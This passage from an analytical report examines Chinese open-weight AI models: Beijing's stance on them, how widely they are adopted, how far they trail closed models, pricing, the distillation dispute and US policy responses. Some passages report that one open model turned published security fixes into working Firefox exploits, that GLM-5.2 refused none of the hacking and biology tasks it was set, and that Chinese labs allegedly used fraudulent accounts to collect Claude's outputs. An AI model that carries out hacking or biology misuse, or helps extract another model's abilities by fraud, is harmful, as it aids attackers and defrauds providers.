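The Strategist reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks open source brings the Communist Party too many political advantages for it to give up. Kristy Loke, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, also expects the commitment to last. She predicts risk tiers, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and sees little incentive for a blanket ban. But she says that whether future Chinese AI takes the form of open-weight releases is "almost beside the point", so her forecast could come true even if the government barred labs from publishing their best models.

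Those who expect a break usually think it would be caused by a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model that found long-standing vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to organisations it trusted, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could strengthen their defences. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk thinks a Chinese model of that kind would probably change Xi's position. She describes a Chinese Glasswing, in which selected companies and ministries get the model first and the public later gets a weaker version. She expects trouble because the lab would have to share its technology with direct competitors and no official would want to take responsibility for the public release.

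Zakaria thinks the lab might publish the model, as Moonshot did with K3, because no procedure exists to catch it. The government would change the rules after the damage was done. Irene Zhang described a third possibility, in which the state takes the model for its own use and lets the company release only a reduced version. Her colleagues gave that a 15% chance.

Webster asks what danger would be great enough to make Beijing restrict open models. He doubts that dissidents using them would be, since the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely and the best models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger, but an open release would matter only if some attacker had the skill, computers and motive to harm China and lacked only a better model. Even a biological scare might lead officials to require safer training data instead of banning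 open weights.

He also suggests that Beijing has time to wait. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months, so the Americans should encounter any new danger first. This is reassuring only if someone in China checks the next Chinese model for the same dangerous ability before its weights are released, and Zakaria doubts that anyone does.

If Sheehan is right, a Chinese model as capable as Mythos should eventually appear as a free download, perhaps after registration and some extra safeguards. If Ottinger is right, several companies at once should start withholding the weights of their strongest models, either until long after the paid service launches or permanently. A single company doing so would be weak evidence for Ottinger's view, because Alibaba has closed models to make money. Ottinger wondered whether Moonshot's delay in publishing K3's weights was already a sign of caution.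 But Moonshot uploaded them a day early, and eleven days would have given people little time to fix vulnerable software.

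## What open releases do to the spread of AI and to US–China competition

Chinese open-weight models have spread widely, including in America. It is much less clear which country gains from this, and the evidence on that question also comes from writers other than Fu.

### From a download to a product

A released model often reaches its users under another name. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming software, launched its own coding model, Composer 2, which it had built by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but it did not mention Kimi in the launch announcement. Airbnb runs customer service tools on Chinese AI, including Alibaba's Qwen, and Pinterest uses Chinese models to improve its recommendations. According to Digital Watch's *China gains ground in global AI race*, American executives find these models faster, cheaper and easier to customise.

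Governments adapt them too. Singapore's national AI programme builds Sea-Lion, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It based earlier versions on models from Meta and Google and switched to Qwen in 2025. A small country has good reason to start from someone else's weights, since adapting a model costs far less than training one from scratch. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which summarises the Stanford brief, adds that Huawei distributes DeepSeek's models across Africa.

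A few years ago, Chinese labs were the ones building on American models. According to Stanford HAI, many built their first models on top of Meta's as they hurried to catch up after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

### What download counts leave out

Chinese open-weight language models had more than 10 billion downloads by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). That is more than one for every person on Earth, so much of the total must come from software that downloads the same files repeatedly. A company's test server may download a model each time it restarts, while a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to a million people.

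National shares are also uncertain. Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads, more than any other country's. It also attributed about half of all downloads to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country. If both were shares of the same total, less than 10% would remain for the United States, Europe and everyone else, so the 41% probably refers to a narrower set of models or a different period.

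Derivatives, the adapted versions that people publish, are better evidence of use because making one takes work. By Hugging Face's count, Qwen had over 113,000 of them by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Meta's Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. But this measure favours families with small models, because almost anyone can retrain a small Qwen, while retraining the full R1 takes a data centre. It also misses products like Composer 2, whose weights Cursor does not publish.

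In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) combined data on downloads, derivative models, inference share and performance for about 1,500 leading open models. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Because several kinds of data agree, the Chinese lead among open models is probably real, even if the exact percentages are off.

Comparing open models with closed ones is harder. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. The Takshashila Institution reports that the share of Chinese open models there rose from 1.2% to nearly 30%. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese labs had built seven of those. But developers who use OpenRouter shop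 around. A bank with an OpenAI contract sends its requests straight to OpenAI, so OpenRouter's data doesn't include them.

In Mozilla's survey of developers, about 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, which Mozilla blames on poor tools for running them.

### Companies that refuse Chinese models

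Nathan Lambert was probably right when he wrote in May 2025 that many companies refuse to use Qwen and DeepSeek. He attributed this to undisclosed training data, which is still undisclosed. These companies also had few alternatives. Willison noted that the licences of Llama and Google's Gemma were restrictive enough to put off a cautious IT department.

By late 2026, though, American businesses no longer generally refused to use Chinese models. An investigation by two committees of the House of Representatives, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models. The committees had a strong incentive to exaggerate the problem, but their named examples support the finding. They also found much of this use hard to track, which is unsurprising given that a product like Composer 2 can be released without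 any mention of Kimi.

Some companies surely still refuse to use Chinese models. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of North American developers named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models, about the same as the 26% who named the cost of computing. The question covered all open models, so the result does not show how many developers objected to Chinese ones in particular.

Those who do object now have a stronger American option in Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on 1 December 2026. The best Chinese open model is still about three months ahead of Ergo.

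### How quickly frontier ability becomes free to download

That comparison comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about how language models work. He used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

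These figures depend on the date, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a longer delay in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight models*, it estimated in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open model for cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Most of the difference from Raschka's figure of three months seems to come from the focus on cybersecurity. On Epoch AI's general index, open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The cybersecurity gap may have narrowed since the October estimate, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out afterward.

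Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in its own cyber tests. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The measured gap between open and closed models can depend as much on the choice of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A lab can tune a model to a public test deliberately, or by accident if the questions end up in its training data. If open-weight labs do this more than closed ones, indexes built on public benchmarks understate the gap.

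All these estimates also measure the gap from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A three-month gap therefore applies only to models that customers can get, and the closed labs may be further ahead.

### What happens to safeguards

A gap of a few months also gives the world a few months to prepare for each new danger, which may be too short. Software makers sometimes publish a security fix in their code before they deliver it to users. Epoch showed in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3, in September 2026, and reported full success in 4% of trials, against 6% for its own Claude Mythos Preview. At such low success rates, it would take nearly two thousand trials of each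 model to tell them apart reliably.

Some open models rarely refuse dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. More refusals would deter casual misuse, but they wouldn't stop a user willing to train them away. A more durable protection is to keep dangerous abilities out of the model, for instance by leaving certain material out of its training data.

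Supporters of openness reply that defenders get the same model as attackers. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists security and the ability to audit among the reasons people adopt open models. Researchers can examine the internal workings of a downloaded model, which an API hides. A hospital can use the model to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone.

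This argument is good for people who would otherwise have no capable model. It is weaker for large software makers, because Anthropic and OpenAI can give them a stronger closed model months earlier, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Even with equal access, defenders have the harder job, because they have to update every computer, while an attacker needs only one that still runs the old version. In the Firefox case, the danger came from the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, so a better model would help defenders only if it shortened that delay.

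### Influence, prices and free inputs

People who argue that China gains from open releases usually start with influence. In Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compares AI models to Hollywood films, which have carried American stories around the world. He says people across Africa use DeepSeek and other Chinese models far more than American ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption.

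The cycle is weaker for open weights than for an app. DeepSeek sees what people type into its own chatbot but learns nothing from a copy running in Nairobi. It benefits only when outsiders publish something it can use, such as a derivative or code that makes the model run faster. Users who care enough can also easily undo the model's influence over opinions, as Perplexity did with R1. Most users won't bother, so Ng may still be right about the effect on people who use the model unmodified.

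Chinese models have put pressure on American prices. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open* (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna scored one point higher on a widely used index, but the DeepSeek model cost 60% less per task, even after OpenAI had cut its price by 80%. Some American commentators accuse China of dumping, which means selling below cost to drive competitors out of business.

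Later prices don't fit the accusation of dumping well. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August 2026, according to Mozilla. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $10 per million of output. Willison noted that this matched the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and was half that of Claude Opus 5.5. The House investigators are more suspicious and conclude that China's "monetization phase has begun". But a dumper recovers its losses by raising prices after competitors have gone, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all still competing. Rival hosts also limit what a lab can charge for an open model.

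American closed labs lose pricing power mainly on work that open models can already do. In an Interconnects AI post, Lambert says open models are in "perpetual catch-up". Once they can handle a task, its price collapses, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable, and people like him still pay for that.

Other Americans gain from the releases. Cursor got a strong base model without paying to train one, American hosting companies earn fees for running Chinese weights, and Airbnb saves money. Little of the money reaches China. All open models earn about 4% of global AI revenue, according to Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report*. An AI investor interviewed in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) expected Chinese developers to take market share abroad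 but thought they were unlikely to match their American rivals' revenue.

How open releases affect US–China competition depends on what the two countries are competing for. If they are competing to build the most capable model, open releases hurt America by reducing the income of the labs that are ahead. Hao Chen of Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia and Meg Rithmire argue that diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy, matters more than frontier capability. On their view, a free Chinese model helps whichever country uses it, and American companies have been quick to do so. China would gain an advantage only if its own firms used the models better, or if foreign users came to depend on Chinese suppliers, which free model files do not require them to do.

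### The distillation dispute

American labs object that some of the abilities China gives away came from their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. The House investigators concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) describes the issue in similar terms.

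Distillation has greater consequences when weights are open, because an ability that one lab copies from Claude becomes available to everyone. But distillation can explain only part of the Chinese labs' progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* calls the distillation campaigns serious, but argues that distillation improves a model only so far and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the Chinese labs' papers. API responses also contain nothing about how a model is built. DeepSeek could learn to imitate Claude's reasoning from them, but it had to work out on its own how to run a large model with so little memory.

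In his Rest of World interview, Tiezhen Wang defended the Chinese labs on other grounds, saying that American labs benefit from Chinese releases in turn. That is true, but DeepSeek permits them to learn from R1, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude.

Anthropic has mostly relied on technical defences against copying. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company stopped users from editing conversation records, which they could do to draw out the model's written reasoning. Such measures make copying slower and more expensive, but a lab that sells access to the public cannot stop it completely because it must provide the answers customers pay for.

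### What Washington has done

The US government has debated harsh measures against Chinese models but adopted few of them. A panel of officials from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Listing the companies would have had limited effect on open weights, because the list restricts what Americans may supply to a company, and downloading a public file doesn't supply the company with anything.

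After Kimi K3 came out in July, U.S. officials considered procurement restrictions and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Zhou found that by mid-October the government had neither blacklisted the labs over distillation nor issued a general policy on it. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was still a bill.

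Many in Congress would now rather compete. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The first group of recommendations that House investigators published on 20 November is headed "Build the American Alternative". Other recommendations would help the government find out where Chinese models are running and penalise those who extract abilities from American ones.

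The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison exaggerates the cost of switching models. A company that rents Qwen from a host can often switch to Ergo by changing a few lines of code and testing the results. Switching would cost Cursor more because it would have to repeat its training on a different base model.

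The US government's most forceful recent step was to issue rules in November 2026 to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chinese labs train many of their best models on such chips through partners abroad, so the rules could slow the next generation of models, but they cannot affect those that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues more generally in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls have to act at the right chokepoints.
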